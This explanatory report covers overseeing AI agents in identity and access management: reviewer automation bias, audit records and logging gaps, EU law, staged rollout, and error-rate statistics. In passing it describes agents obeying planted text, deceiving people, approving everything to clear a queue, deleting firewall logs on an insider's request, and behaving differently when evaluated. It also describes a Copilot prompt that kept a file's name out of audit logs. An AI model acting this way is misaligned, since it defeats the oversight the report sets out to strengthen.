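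Some products also display the model's confidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how such signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate, so a confidence score can't replace checking the records.

### Deciding first, and deciding twice

Another way to reduce automation bias is to have people record their own verdict before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this has reduced over-reliance in other fields. The pathology experts worked this way and rarely let wrong advice overturn a correct judgement. However, the published comparison doesn't include experts who saw the advice first, so judging first may not be why. No one appears to have tested this approach with identity administrators.

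It would also use up much of the time the assistant saves, since Natasha would have to investigate before reading the summary. The bank could reserve it for privileged accounts and a small random share of the rest. Those cases would also show how often the assistant and an independent person disagree.

For administrative roles, a bank can require a second approver. Security staff in the interviews already use this rule for some decisions, such as releasing a new response plan, but they gave no measurements, and no trial of it with AI recommendations seems to exist. Its value depends on how independent the two people are. Suppose each would miss 46% of wrong all-clears. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss about 21%:

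0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.21

If Helen and the second approver read the same misleading summary, they may miss the same cases, and the second approval will add little. It may even make the review worse if Helen reads less carefully because somebody else will check. The second approver should therefore start from the directory and log records, and make her own decision before seeing Helen's.

### When people almost never disagree

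Organisations can also track how often people override the AI, which Microsoft supports for access reviews through Security Copilot. But a very low override rate can mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. In both cases below, reviewers handle 1,000 recommendations, override 2% of them and never override a correct one.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Override rate | Errors left |
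|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 2% | 180 |

There is a third possibility. If the tool made no mistakes, all 20 overrides were errors by the reviewers.

Approval is also weak evidence that people trust the tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. For access reviews, NHIMG proposes checking whether the approval rate stays near 100% when the people under review change. If managers approve 99% of access for a stable payroll team and 99% for a group full of former contractors, they probably aren't reading the lists. NHIMG blames the design of the reviews more than the reviewers, because the lists often include far too much.

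The most direct way to tell the two cases in the table apart is to plant wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. If Helen catches 18 out of 20, her low override rate probably means the tool is good, but the rate means very little if she catches only three. Bono's trial and the test of dangerous commands both used this method to measure people's attention. No one has tested whether regularly planting errors would also make administrators more careful.

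The planted errors should include wrong all-clears, with explanations as convincing as the real ones. In Bono's trial, seeing a wrong all-clear raised the analysts' error rate by 29 percentage points, compared with 6 for a wrong malicious verdict. The bank also has to make sure that approving a planted error has no effect. Otherwise, if Helen misses an unnecessary administrative role during a test, Karita could actually receive it.

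## What must be recorded, and what do the rules require?

An organisation has to save the evidence for an access decision when it makes the decision, because an auditor may have to find out months later why somebody kept or lost access. By then the directory has changed, the sign-in log may have expired, and the vendor may have replaced the model. Running the agent again could also give a different answer. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may act differently even when prompts appear identical.

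### One decision, written out

In *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*, written for Okta, Apostolu says records should show which identity started an activity, what authority it received, which systems it reached and whether it stayed within its limits. An auditor could use these records to tell whether an agent broke its rules. To judge whether the agent decided well, the auditor would also need the model's version, the queries, their results and what the approver saw.

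Take Phil, who works in Personal Care but belongs to the Fresh Skin group. Suppose an agent recommends removing him, and Debby, who owns the group, agrees. A complete record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Review 212 of the Fresh Skin group, opened by Debby on 7 September 2026 at 09:00 UTC |
| Agent | Agent identity 03, allowed to read users and groups and to save recommendations |
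| Model | The vendor's exact model version; version 12 of the agent's instructions; version 4 of the scoring formula |
| Queries | 09:02:11, direct members of the group, by object ID; 09:02:14, the manager of each member |
| Records returned | First query: 4 rows. Second query: 4 rows, with Phil's manager in Personal Care. Copies saved |
| Recommendation | Remove Phil, average distance 4 (others 2.7), with the explanation Debby saw, word for word |
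| Approver | Debby, signed in as herself, 8 September at 14:10. She did not open the returned records |
| Action | Phil removed from the group at 14:10:09 under Debby's identity. Result: success. Audit entry 88170 |
| Reversal | Phil restored on 10 September at 10:32 by Irwin. Reason: he tests products for both divisions |

The auditor can now see that both queries worked and returned accurate data, but that neither could show what Phil does at work. Debby approved the removal without opening the records, and Phil lost access for almost two days. From the directory's log alone, the auditor would know only that Debby removed Phil and Irwin put him back.

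The row counts and exact queries matter most when a search finds nothing, because an auditor needs the time window and table name to tell whether the search was done properly. The copies matter because the same query would return a different result after Phil changes manager.

The reversal belongs in the same record as the decision. If Irwin restores Phil's access through an ordinary help-desk ticket, the organisation may count the removal as a success, and the agent may recommend it again in spring.

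### Why the model's reasons aren't enough

A model could explain the recommendation by writing, "Phil's access appears to be left over from an earlier role." This is a guess, because neither query returned anything about an earlier role, but an auditor who had only the explanation couldn't know that.

The explanation may also describe a decision the model didn't make. For example, the language model in Microsoft's Access Review Agent only writes the justification for a recommendation, so an auditor would need the agent's scoring formula and inputs to learn why it recommended a removal.

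An agent that searches the organisation's data may still fill gaps from what its model learned in training, and ASD's ACSC and its partners note that the output often doesn't show where it has done so. They recommend that agents cite sources for the key parts of a response, and that logs record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. The program that runs the searches, rather than the model, should write those log entries, as the Executor does in AIDA.

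The explanation is still worth saving because it shows what Debby read before she agreed. If planted text led the model to describe a new administrative role as "restoring access", the saved explanation would help show why a careful approver accepted it.

### Whose decision was it?

The Access Review Agent's recommendations were recorded under its own identity, and the final decisions under the reviewer's. This is sensible, since the reviewer had the authority to reject the recommendations. But an auditor who reads only the decisions can't tell that an agent made recommendations. To learn how often reviewers followed the agent, she has to match each decision with its recommendation, which is tedious unless both have the same decision number.

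The problem was worse when an agent ran under an administrator's identity, as this one did at launch, because its recommendations then appeared under the name of somebody who may never have looked at them. Microsoft also warned that removing the agent deleted its activity and metrics, although the recommendations and justifications for finished reviews stayed available in Teams. Customers who wanted to keep the activity history had to save it first.

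An agent may also act under a different identity from the person who started it. Shamir (2026) calls this a fundamental security problem in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, which announces a product that maps the connections between the two. When Ravi asks an agent with its own identity to reset a password, the record shows who requested the reset and what carried it out only if it names both Ravi and the agent.

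An agent that borrows a person's sign-in can be harder still to trace. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, had an agent send an email from his own account in May 2026, with the subject line "Here is your invoice". He needed three logs to establish what had happened:

1. The Exchange log gave the recipient, the subject, Graeber's username and the agent's identifier. The IP address belonged to Microsoft.
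2. The log of requests to Microsoft Graph gave the sender's real IP address.
3. The sign-in log gave the agent's name and showed that it had received a token on Graeber's behalf.

Shared identifiers let Graeber match the three with confidence. But no field explicitly recorded that an agent had acted for a person. He inferred it from two values, one that marked the actor as an agent and one that marked the account behind it as human. The message wouldn't have been in his Sent folder either, because the request included an instruction for Exchange not to keep a copy there.

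Those logs at least contained an agent identifier. Petri's *The Agents Entra Can't See* argues that the biggest risk comes from agents that work through ordinary user accounts on trusted devices. Suppose Ravi installs an assistant on his laptop, and it operates the admin console in his browser, where he is already signed in. When it resets Karita's password, Entra records that Ravi did it. If the reset was a mistake, Ravi may be blamed for something he never saw, or he could make the mistake himself and blame the assistant. The bank can't tell from the directory's records which of them did it, so it would need evidence from the laptop.

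### What Microsoft's logs capture

Security Copilot can send its records to Purview, Microsoft's product for auditing and data protection, but according to Microsoft, an administrator first has to turn this on. The general audit log then holds changes to settings and basic facts about use, such as who sent a prompt and when. The text of prompts and responses goes to a separate part of Purview, Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) for AI, which needs its own setup and policies.

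| Log | What it should show | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Security Copilot entries in Purview's audit log | Changes to settings; who used it and when | Off until an administrator turns it on |
| DSPM for AI | The text of prompts and responses | Needs separate setup |
| Entra audit log | Each directory change, who made it, and whether that account is an agent | The agent fields may be wrong |
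| Entra sign-in logs | Sign-ins by agents | Agents can appear in any of four logs |

A bank that turns on only the first of these could prove that Natasha asked a question at 10:14, but not what she asked or what the assistant told her. Microsoft's overview also doesn't mention the model version or the rows used to produce an answer, so the bank should test whether its own records include them.

Purview keeps audit records for 180 days by default, but customers can set a longer period. If Woodgrove Bank keeps the default and reviews access once a year, last year's records will expire before the next review.

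Microsoft says the agentType field in the Entra audit log shows whether an agent started a change, carried it out or was its target. In a second test from May 2026, Graeber had an agent add a new credential to an application. The audit entry labelled the agent "notAgentic" and contained no IP address. An administrator who filtered the log for agents would have missed the change. Entra's agent identities were still in preview at the time, so Microsoft may have fixed this since.

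The entry also had no identifier linking it to the request behind it, so Graeber matched the two by time and agent ID. The request he chose came 59 seconds before the audit entry, but the application in its address differs from the one in the entry. This may just be a mistake in the article, or he may have matched the change to the wrong request, which is the danger he warns about when logs lack a shared identifier.

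### A file that left no name

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from Security Copilot, helps staff with documents and email. In July 2025, Zack Korman, the technology chief of a software startup, noticed that he could get it to read a file without the audit log recording the file's name. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, asking Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it was enough to produce an empty log entry.

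According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important", fixed it on 17 August 2025 and decided not to notify customers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which the writer told Copilot not to link to or cite a file, and the audit record still listed the files Copilot had used. Only one person tested one prompt, but the result independently confirms that the original trick no longer worked.

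A thief with access to Karita's account that summer could have had Copilot summarise a salary file, and the file's name wouldn't have appeared in the Copilot record. An investigator who finds no file names in records from before 17 August 2025 therefore can't conclude that nobody read the files.

Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log some changes to an agent's settings, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Administrators can look for such gaps by making a harmless change, such as adding a test account to an empty group through the agent, and checking that every expected field appears in the log.

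### Advice and binding law

Most of the detailed instructions on recording what agents do are advisory. The binding laws cover agents in less detail, but an organisation can face penalties for breaking those laws.

| Rules | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI agents | Advice from six national agencies | Published 1 May 2026 |
| NIST's general security controls | Binding on US federal agencies, voluntary for most others | In force |
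| NIST's agent identity project | Unfinished | None set |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding EU law | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, employment category | Binding EU law | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |

A contract or an industry regulator can make advice mandatory. For example, if Woodgrove Bank promises a customer that it follows NIST's controls, the customer can hold the bank to that promise.

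### What the six agencies recommend

Two US agencies, including CISA, issued the joint guidance with one agency each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance sorts the risks of AI agents into five categories. The last column of the table applies them to identity work, using examples that are not from the guidance.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
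|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its credentials | An onboarding agent can assign any role |
| Design and configuration | Weak setup, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts | An agent keeps using a permission that Helen removed at noon |
| Behaviour | An agent misreads its goal, deceives people or obeys planted text | An agent told to clear the review queue approves everybody |
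| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent wrongly clears Karita's session, so another restores the thief's access |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Three agents handled Sam's request, and each log covers only part of it |

The guidance calls for each agent to have a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys. The organisation should keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not on it. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. A register would help with an abandoned migration agent, but not with the assistant in Ravi's browser, which has no identity of its own to check.

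The agencies ask for logs of prompts, tool calls, decisions, actions and changes to privileges. They acknowledge that these logs are very large and repetitive, and suggest storage-efficient methods. They also want agents to have no write access to logs. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider tells an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies say a request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

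The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need human approval, so that the agent can't exempt itself. No agent should take a high-impact action without prior approval, and the organisation should decide in advance who is responsible for errors. The guidance doesn't cover how to keep an approver attentive through 60 requests.

ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out much of what vendors now sell for identity work. Assigning an administrative role is risky and sensitive, and even reading the sign-in log reveals where staff have been. Yet the same document recommends controls for high-stakes actions, including agreement among several agents plus a person's approval, without reconciling this with the limit to low-risk tasks. A cautious organisation would let agents prepare recommendations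 about ordinary accounts and keep them away from administrative roles until the evidence improves.

### NIST's controls, old and new

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already publishes a catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. It predates AI agents, but several of its controls fit them well:

- Account management (AC-2) requires an organisation to approve new accounts, monitor their use, review them regularly and disable those it no longer needs.
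- Separation of duties (AC-5) requires it to identify duties that one person shouldn't combine and to set permissions accordingly.
- Content of audit records (AU-3) requires each record to show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what result, and who or what was involved.
- Non-repudiation (AU-10) requires evidence strong enough that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it.

For agents, separation of duties means the agent that requests Sam's access shouldn't also approve it or be able to edit the log. Two agents don't necessarily provide that separation, because the same planted text could mislead both, or one administrator could control both and make them agree.

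The sample record for Phil includes the model's version and the evidence behind a recommendation, which AU-3 doesn't require. The Ravi case shows how an agent using a person's account undermines AU-10, because Entra's record can't show whether the person or the agent acted.

NIST plans to add sets of controls adapted to AI, called overlays, with one for single agents and another for several agents working together. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. NIST (2026) asked for public comments by 2 April on identification, authorisation, auditing, non-repudiation and defences against prompt injection.

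The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to one of its authors, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST says in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* that it has released a summary of the responses and will now publish material and take comments on a rolling basis. Drawing on the responses, NIST writes that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades. This suggests that organisations can start with existing controls instead of waiting for new ones.

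### When could a lockout fall under the GDPR?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, she can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

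Suppose Woodgrove Bank has an office in Dublin, where an agent wrongly disables the account of Niamh, a loan officer. If an administrator restores it within half an hour, the effect is probably too small for Article 22. If the account stays disabled for two weeks and Niamh loses pay or faces dismissal, the article could well apply. Cases in between are uncertain because the article sets no threshold for hours without access or amount of lost pay.

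Having a person click to approve a decision may not take it outside Article 22. European data protection regulators say the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and their involvement must be more than a token gesture. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts, after finding that human involvement was little more than symbolic. The bank would have a weak defence if its approver had one minute per case and almost never refused.

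The recommendation itself might count as the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might cover an agent's verdict of "compromised" if administrators nearly always act on it, but a stolen session is very different from a loan, so a court could decide otherwise.

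An investigation that ends with a summary for Natasha to assess falls outside Article 22, because it makes no decision. The rest of the GDPR still applies. The bank needs a lawful reason to process staff sign-ins, must tell staff about the processing, and may keep the data only as long as it needs to. That time limit also applies to the audit record. Phil's record contains little that is private, but Karita's would include her location, her devices and her email activity. The bank could keep the decision and its supporting rows for several years, restrict who can open them, and delete unrelated sign-ins much sooner.

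(Karita works in Leeds, so British law would govern her case. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 there with looser rules, which still give people a right to contest significant automated decisions.)

### When could an investigation fall under the AI Act?

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In employment, these include systems intended to make decisions that affect the terms or termination of a working relationship, and systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

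A tool that looks for people using stolen staff accounts doesn't obviously fit. It monitors activity on Karita's account, but its purpose is to find out whether somebody else is using the account. That changes if the bank uses the same tool to find employees who break the rules and passes the results to managers for disciplinary action. The tool then evaluates workers' behaviour, and its reports may affect whether they keep their jobs.

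Two features of the Act make the boundary harder to draw. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, give cybersecurity tools some leeway in the biometric and critical infrastructure categories but none in the employment category. The Act also exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, which might cover an assistant that gathers sign-ins for Natasha. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, and the GDPR's definition of profiling can include automated evaluation of a person's behaviour, location or movements. A tool that scores how unusual each employee's sign-ins are may come close to profiling.

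These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for the employment category, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. An employer with a high-risk system will then have to assign competent people to oversee it, tell workers and their representatives before using it, and keep the system's automatic logs, where the employer controls them, for at least six months. Purview's 180-day default would be slightly too short, because six calendar months contain at least 181 days.

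## What should an assistant prove before it is trusted with an access decision?

How much an assistant should prove before it takes part in an access decision depends on what happens when it is wrong. An assistant that summarises sign-ins well enough for Natasha may still be far too unreliable to choose who becomes a User Administrator.

### Which errors do the most damage?

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't rank identity decisions. The ranking below, from least to most dangerous, is a judgement based on the cases of Karita, Sam and their colleagues, and a hospital might well order it differently. It leaves out likelihood, which a test has to measure, and adds the time before somebody notices an error, because the damage usually grows until then.

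| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | When somebody would notice | Can the organisation undo it? | Most an agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a sign-in | The reader may clear a thief or suspect a traveller | At once, if she opens the records | Yes, until somebody acts on it | Write the summary alone |
| Revoke a session | The user has to sign in again | Within minutes | Yes, by signing in again | Act alone within limits |
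| Disable an ordinary account | Lost work, or worse for a nurse at night | Within hours | Yes, apart from the lost work | Act with approval, or alone during a fast attack |
| Remove dormant access | A missed tax filing | Weeks or months later | Yes, if somebody kept a list | Act with approval |
| Clear a risky user | A thief stays in the account | Perhaps never | No, the thief keeps what he read | Recommend, with checks on a sample |
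| Issue a first credential | An impostor becomes an employee | When the real employee can't register | Only the credential | Answer questions about setup |
| Grant a privileged role | The wrong person can take over other accounts | Perhaps never | Only the role | Gather facts for a person |

Complaints reveal only some of these errors. If an agent wrongly disables Karita's account, she phones the help desk, but if it wrongly makes Sam a User Administrator, he may not notice and has little reason to complain if he does. A bank that judged its agent by help-desk calls would hear about the lockouts but almost none of the excess access, and might then adjust the agent to grant more access.

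Removing dormant access can cause problems that go unnoticed for months, because nobody is using the access when it is removed. If an agent removes a bank payroll officer's access to the tax-filing application in November, nobody finds out until April, and by then the bank may have no record of exactly what access she had.

Removals that each look sensible can also combine to lock administrators out of their roles. Microsoft describes a tenant in which every Global Administrator and Privileged Role Administrator is eligible for the role but not active in it, activation needs approval, and nobody has named any approvers. The default approvers are people whose role is active, and there are none, so nobody can approve an activation. An agent could cause this by applying least privilege to one administrator after another.

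### Five stages

Suppose Woodgrove Bank wants an agent that ends the sessions of accounts it judges to be stolen. The six agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases, evaluating it continuously and reducing its autonomy after failures. The bank could do this in five stages.

| Stage | What to measure | Pass condition | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay past cases | Missed thefts and false accusations, separately for each type of account | No more missed thefts than the bank's analysts on the same cases, and none on privileged accounts | The agent misses a theft that the logs clearly showed |
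| Run in parallel without effect | Verdicts on live cases, compared with the analysts' | Three months and at least 300 cases, with error rates no worse than in the replay | A kind of error that the replay didn't reveal |
| Recommend only | Errors that remain after a person decides | Reviewers catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors and do no worse than without the agent | Reviewers start to miss planted errors |
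| Act with approval | Whether each change matches the approved request, and how long a reversal takes | 200 changes without a mismatch, and a successful restoration drill | Any change that nobody approved |
| Act alone within limits | A random sample of the agent's actions and of the cases it left alone | Errors stay below a limit the bank set in advance | The agent reaches a cap, misses a planted theft or leaves a gap in the log, or the vendor changes the model |

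Increasing autonomy gradually, having humans approve high-impact actions and reducing autonomy after failures all come from the agencies' guidance. The silent parallel run, the planted errors and all the numbers are suggestions with no official standing. A bank should set its own numbers before it starts, so that nobody lowers a standard after the agent fails to meet it. Many agents should never reach the last stage, whatever their scores. The last column of the ranking gives the limit on autonomy for each decision.

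ALERT-BENCH is a good model for the replay. Tsegai and colleagues kept the original timestamps and computer names and stored the answers where the agent couldn't reach them.

A bank that replays its own cases to test an agent should also hide everything recorded after the moment when the agent would have had to decide. Later log entries can reveal the answer. If Natasha reset Karita's password at 12:10, for example, an agent that finds the reset can guess that Karita's account was stolen.

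Old cases also include analysts' mistakes. If an analyst wrongly dismissed a theft last year, the replay will count an agent's correct detection as an error. Thefts that nobody flagged won't be in the collection. Planted compromises help with both problems. An employee can sign in to a test account at the Leeds office, copy the session to a rented server abroad and register a second phone, so the bank knows the right answer. The test account should have no access to anything valuable. Staff should vary the method, or the test will show only that the agent recognises one trick.

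The bank should also mix simulated thefts in with live cases. The agencies warn that AI agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated, so an agent that does well in an obvious test might do worse in routine work.

In the parallel run, analysts shouldn't see the agent's verdict until they have reached their own, since a wrong all-clear makes people more likely to miss an attack. A second analyst then settles the disagreements without knowing who gave which verdict. This stage also exposes the agent to conditions that a replay lacks, such as log entries that arrive late and searches that the service rejects when it is busy. A three-month run will include the end of a quarter, when accountants use applications they haven't opened for weeks.

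### What do 300 correct decisions prove?

Suppose the agent makes 300 independent decisions in a test and gets them all right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a perfect run would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is just under one in twenty, so by the usual standard of 95% confidence, the test rules out an error rate of 1% or more. It can't rule out a rate slightly below 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost exactly the same limit:

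Highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ number of decisions = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

An error rate of 1% means about 500 errors in 50,000 decisions. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show whether it is. To lower the upper limit to 50 errors, the agent would need to make about 3,000 correct test decisions in a row.

One mistake in the test raises the requirement considerably. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the bank would need:

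| Errors in the test | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The bank has to choose a row beforehand. If it starts with 299 cases, sees an error and keeps adding cases until the numbers look good enough, it no longer has 95% confidence.

A vendor may instead report an ordinary margin of error, calculated from √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the error rate in the test and n is the number of decisions. If the test finds no errors, this formula gives a margin of zero, as if the agent could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of calculation for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

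Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. An identity team should ask the same questions about an agent with no recorded errors. If nobody rechecked the accounts it cleared, that record shows only that nobody complained.

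The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, and the subgroups are usually small. Suppose only 20 of the 300 test cases were thefts, and the agent caught them all. The shortcut is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula gives:

Highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

So the agent might still miss one theft in seven. If the 300 cases included only ten contractors, the error rate for contractors could be as high as 26% by the same formula. A random sample might not contain any guests, people back from long leave or emergency accounts, so the bank should choose extra cases of these types and report their results separately.

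Few organisations can prove a low miss rate on their own, because few have 300 confirmed thefts to test on. They could pool cases with other organisations, though each would have to share sensitive logs. Or they could give the agent work in which a miss matters less. Ending suspicious sessions is suitable work if the agent leaves every case open for the analysts. Karita then loses a few minutes to a false alarm, and when the agent misses a theft, Natasha still has the case in her queue. If the agent also closed the cases it considered harmless, the bank would need far stronger evidence.

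### When errors share a cause

This arithmetic assumes that the 300 decisions are independent, which they rarely are in practice. If the agent confuses the time of detection with the time of the sign-in, it will probably do so in every case where the two are far apart. The test will miss this fault if it includes no such cases, and if it includes 50, it will probably record 50 errors with the same cause.

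A weakness of ALERT-BENCH is its narrow range of attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues report that two detection rules, both triggered by failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225.

Statisticians call groups of similar cases clusters. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), if the results within a cluster always agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation. For results that agree only partly, they use a correction called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing cultural values in language models, gives as:

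Design effect = 1 + ρ × (cases per cluster − 1)

Here ρ (rho) runs from 0, when results in a cluster are unrelated, to 1, when they always agree. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases they are worth. Suppose the bank's 300 cases come from 30 incidents with ten accounts each, and the agent gets them all right. The rule of three then gives roughly these limits:

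| ρ | Design effect | Independent cases | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 50,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% | 950 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5% | 2,750 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 5,000 |

The bank can't estimate ρ, the correlation between results in the same cluster, from a perfect score, because an agent that is always right gives the same result in every cluster. The bank has to choose a cautious value based on how it selected the cases. Thirty separate incidents will generally give it more evidence about the agent's reliability than 300 accounts from three phishing campaigns.

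Running the same case repeatedly doesn't get around this. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated runs as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

Errors with a shared cause can also arrive together. If a large company makes 50,000 decisions a year and 500 are wrong, a help desk can manage unrelated errors, which average between one and two a day, but a shared cause may produce all 500 on the same morning.

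### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

On a holiday weekend in April 2025, Entra marked accounts in many organisations as compromised and locked their owners out. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes one of these lockouts first-hand. The account's owner found on Saturday morning that he couldn't sign in to Teams, and he got back in by resetting his password.

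He reproduces the explanation Microsoft's support staff gave customers. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been logging refresh tokens, which programs use to renew their access, for a small percentage of users. It should have logged only data about the tokens, so it corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. In doing so, it accidentally generated alerts that those users' credentials might be compromised. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson also confirmed the false alerts to a news site.

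Microsoft has confirmed the main cause, but some details remain unclear. Its statement dates the alerts to 20 April, but the writer's audit log shows that the trouble began at 05:01 UTC on 19 April. The statement also doesn't mention MACE Credential Revocation, a new Entra application that many administrators blamed and that had appeared in his tenant about a minute earlier.

The scale is also uncertain, because nobody seems to have verified either of the reported figures. TechNadu's *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* repeats forum posts in which one IT provider said it lost about a third of its managed accounts within an hour, and another administrator reported more than 20,000 alerts overnight.

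Nothing in these accounts suggests a language model was involved. Ordinary software wrongly flagged many people at once, and an AI agent could easily have made things worse by treating Entra's risk level as evidence. Replaying past cases probably wouldn't have prepared an agent for this, since the alerts came from an unusual clean-up.

The mistake was easier to see across many accounts than in one. In a Reddit post that TechRadar quotes, an administrator reported finding no risky sign-ins and no other detections. Every affected user had a second factor, and their risk had jumped from zero to high. An agent that examined only one of these users might reasonably have suspected a leaked password. A fixed rule could have compared the accounts and stopped the agent when several unrelated people became high-risk within minutes on the same single piece of evidence.

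Administrators also reported an error code that appears when a Conditional Access policy blocks a sign-in. In those tenants, the customer's own policy had probably locked users out in response to Microsoft's false alert. A bank that limits only its AI agent could still have users locked out by such a policy.

### When the vendor changes the model

A pass applies only to the combination of model, instructions, search tools and log format that the bank tested. If the vendor replaces the model, the bank should stop letting the agent act alone, replay the old cases with the new model and then run it in parallel for a few weeks. If the instructions change or a log field is renamed, the bank should at least replay the old cases.

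The bank should compare the two models case by case. Suppose each makes six errors in 400 cases, but the old model wrongly accuses six travellers while the new one misses six stolen contractor accounts. The new model is then much more dangerous. The comparison is quick because an analyst has to read only the 12 cases where the verdicts differ.

A vendor may also change the model without telling anyone. To detect this, the bank can run the same 50 cases every week and check whether several verdicts change at once. It first needs to run them a few times on an unchanged model to learn how much the answers normally vary. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping versions of an agent so that an organisation can return to one that behaved well. A customer of a cloud service can do this only if the vendor keeps the old version available, so the contract should cover both that and notice of changes.

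The bank has to reserve some cases for testing and not use them to revise the agent's instructions. If it rewrites the instructions after every failed replay and then replays the same cases, the score will rise even if the agent is no better at new ones.

### Caps on the number of changes

No realistic test can rule out a rare fault with a shared cause, so an organisation also has to limit how much damage such a fault can do. Microsoft describes two such limits in its own products. Entra Connect Sync copies changes from a company's own directory to the cloud. By default, if more than 500 deletions are waiting, it stops before deleting anything and emails a warning. The separate provisioning service quarantines a job that reaches the deletion threshold an administrator has set, until somebody allows or rejects it.

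Microsoft advises customers to adjust the default limit of 500 deletions to suit their size. At a bank with 3,000 staff, that default would let a faulty job delete a sixth of its employees' accounts. Both checks count only deletions, so an agent that disabled 400 accounts or emptied the payroll group might not trigger either.

The bank therefore needs its own caps for an agent, in software the agent can't change. A simple formula gives the largest number of people an error can reach:

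People affected = changes allowed per hour × hours until somebody notices

If an agent may disable 20 accounts an hour and the bank notices a fault within two hours, the fault affects at most 40 people. If the agent removes dormant access at the same rate and nobody notices for 60 days, the limit is 28,800, which is more people than the bank employs. An hourly cap therefore works only for errors that people notice quickly. For dormant access, the bank should limit the number of removals per month and suspend access before deleting it. It should also tell the user and her manager, and keep a list of what it removed for at least a year.

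Caps can slow the response to a real attack. The phishing campaign that reached 3,000 users in 85 minutes could have produced far more than 20 stolen accounts in an hour. An agent that reaches its cap should therefore immediately call a person who can raise the cap or stop the agent. It shouldn't resume automatically in the next hour, because a faulty agent would then lock out 20 more people every hour all night.

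### Accounts that no agent may touch

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency-access accounts that don't depend on the company's own directory or on any one employee. It advises customers to give these accounts a phishing-resistant authentication method different from the one administrators normally use, and to exclude them from every policy that could block their sign-in. It also recommends testing them at least every 90 days and alerting other administrators whenever somebody uses one.

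These accounts permanently hold the most powerful role and almost never sign in, so an agent looking for dormant access would put them near the top of its list. Microsoft warns that their credentials must not be cleaned up automatically for lack of use. The agent should therefore have no permission to change the accounts, the group that contains them or the policies that exempt them.

It also makes sense to protect the ordinary administrators on duty. A fixed rule could stop an agent from disabling any administrator unless at least two others could still sign in.

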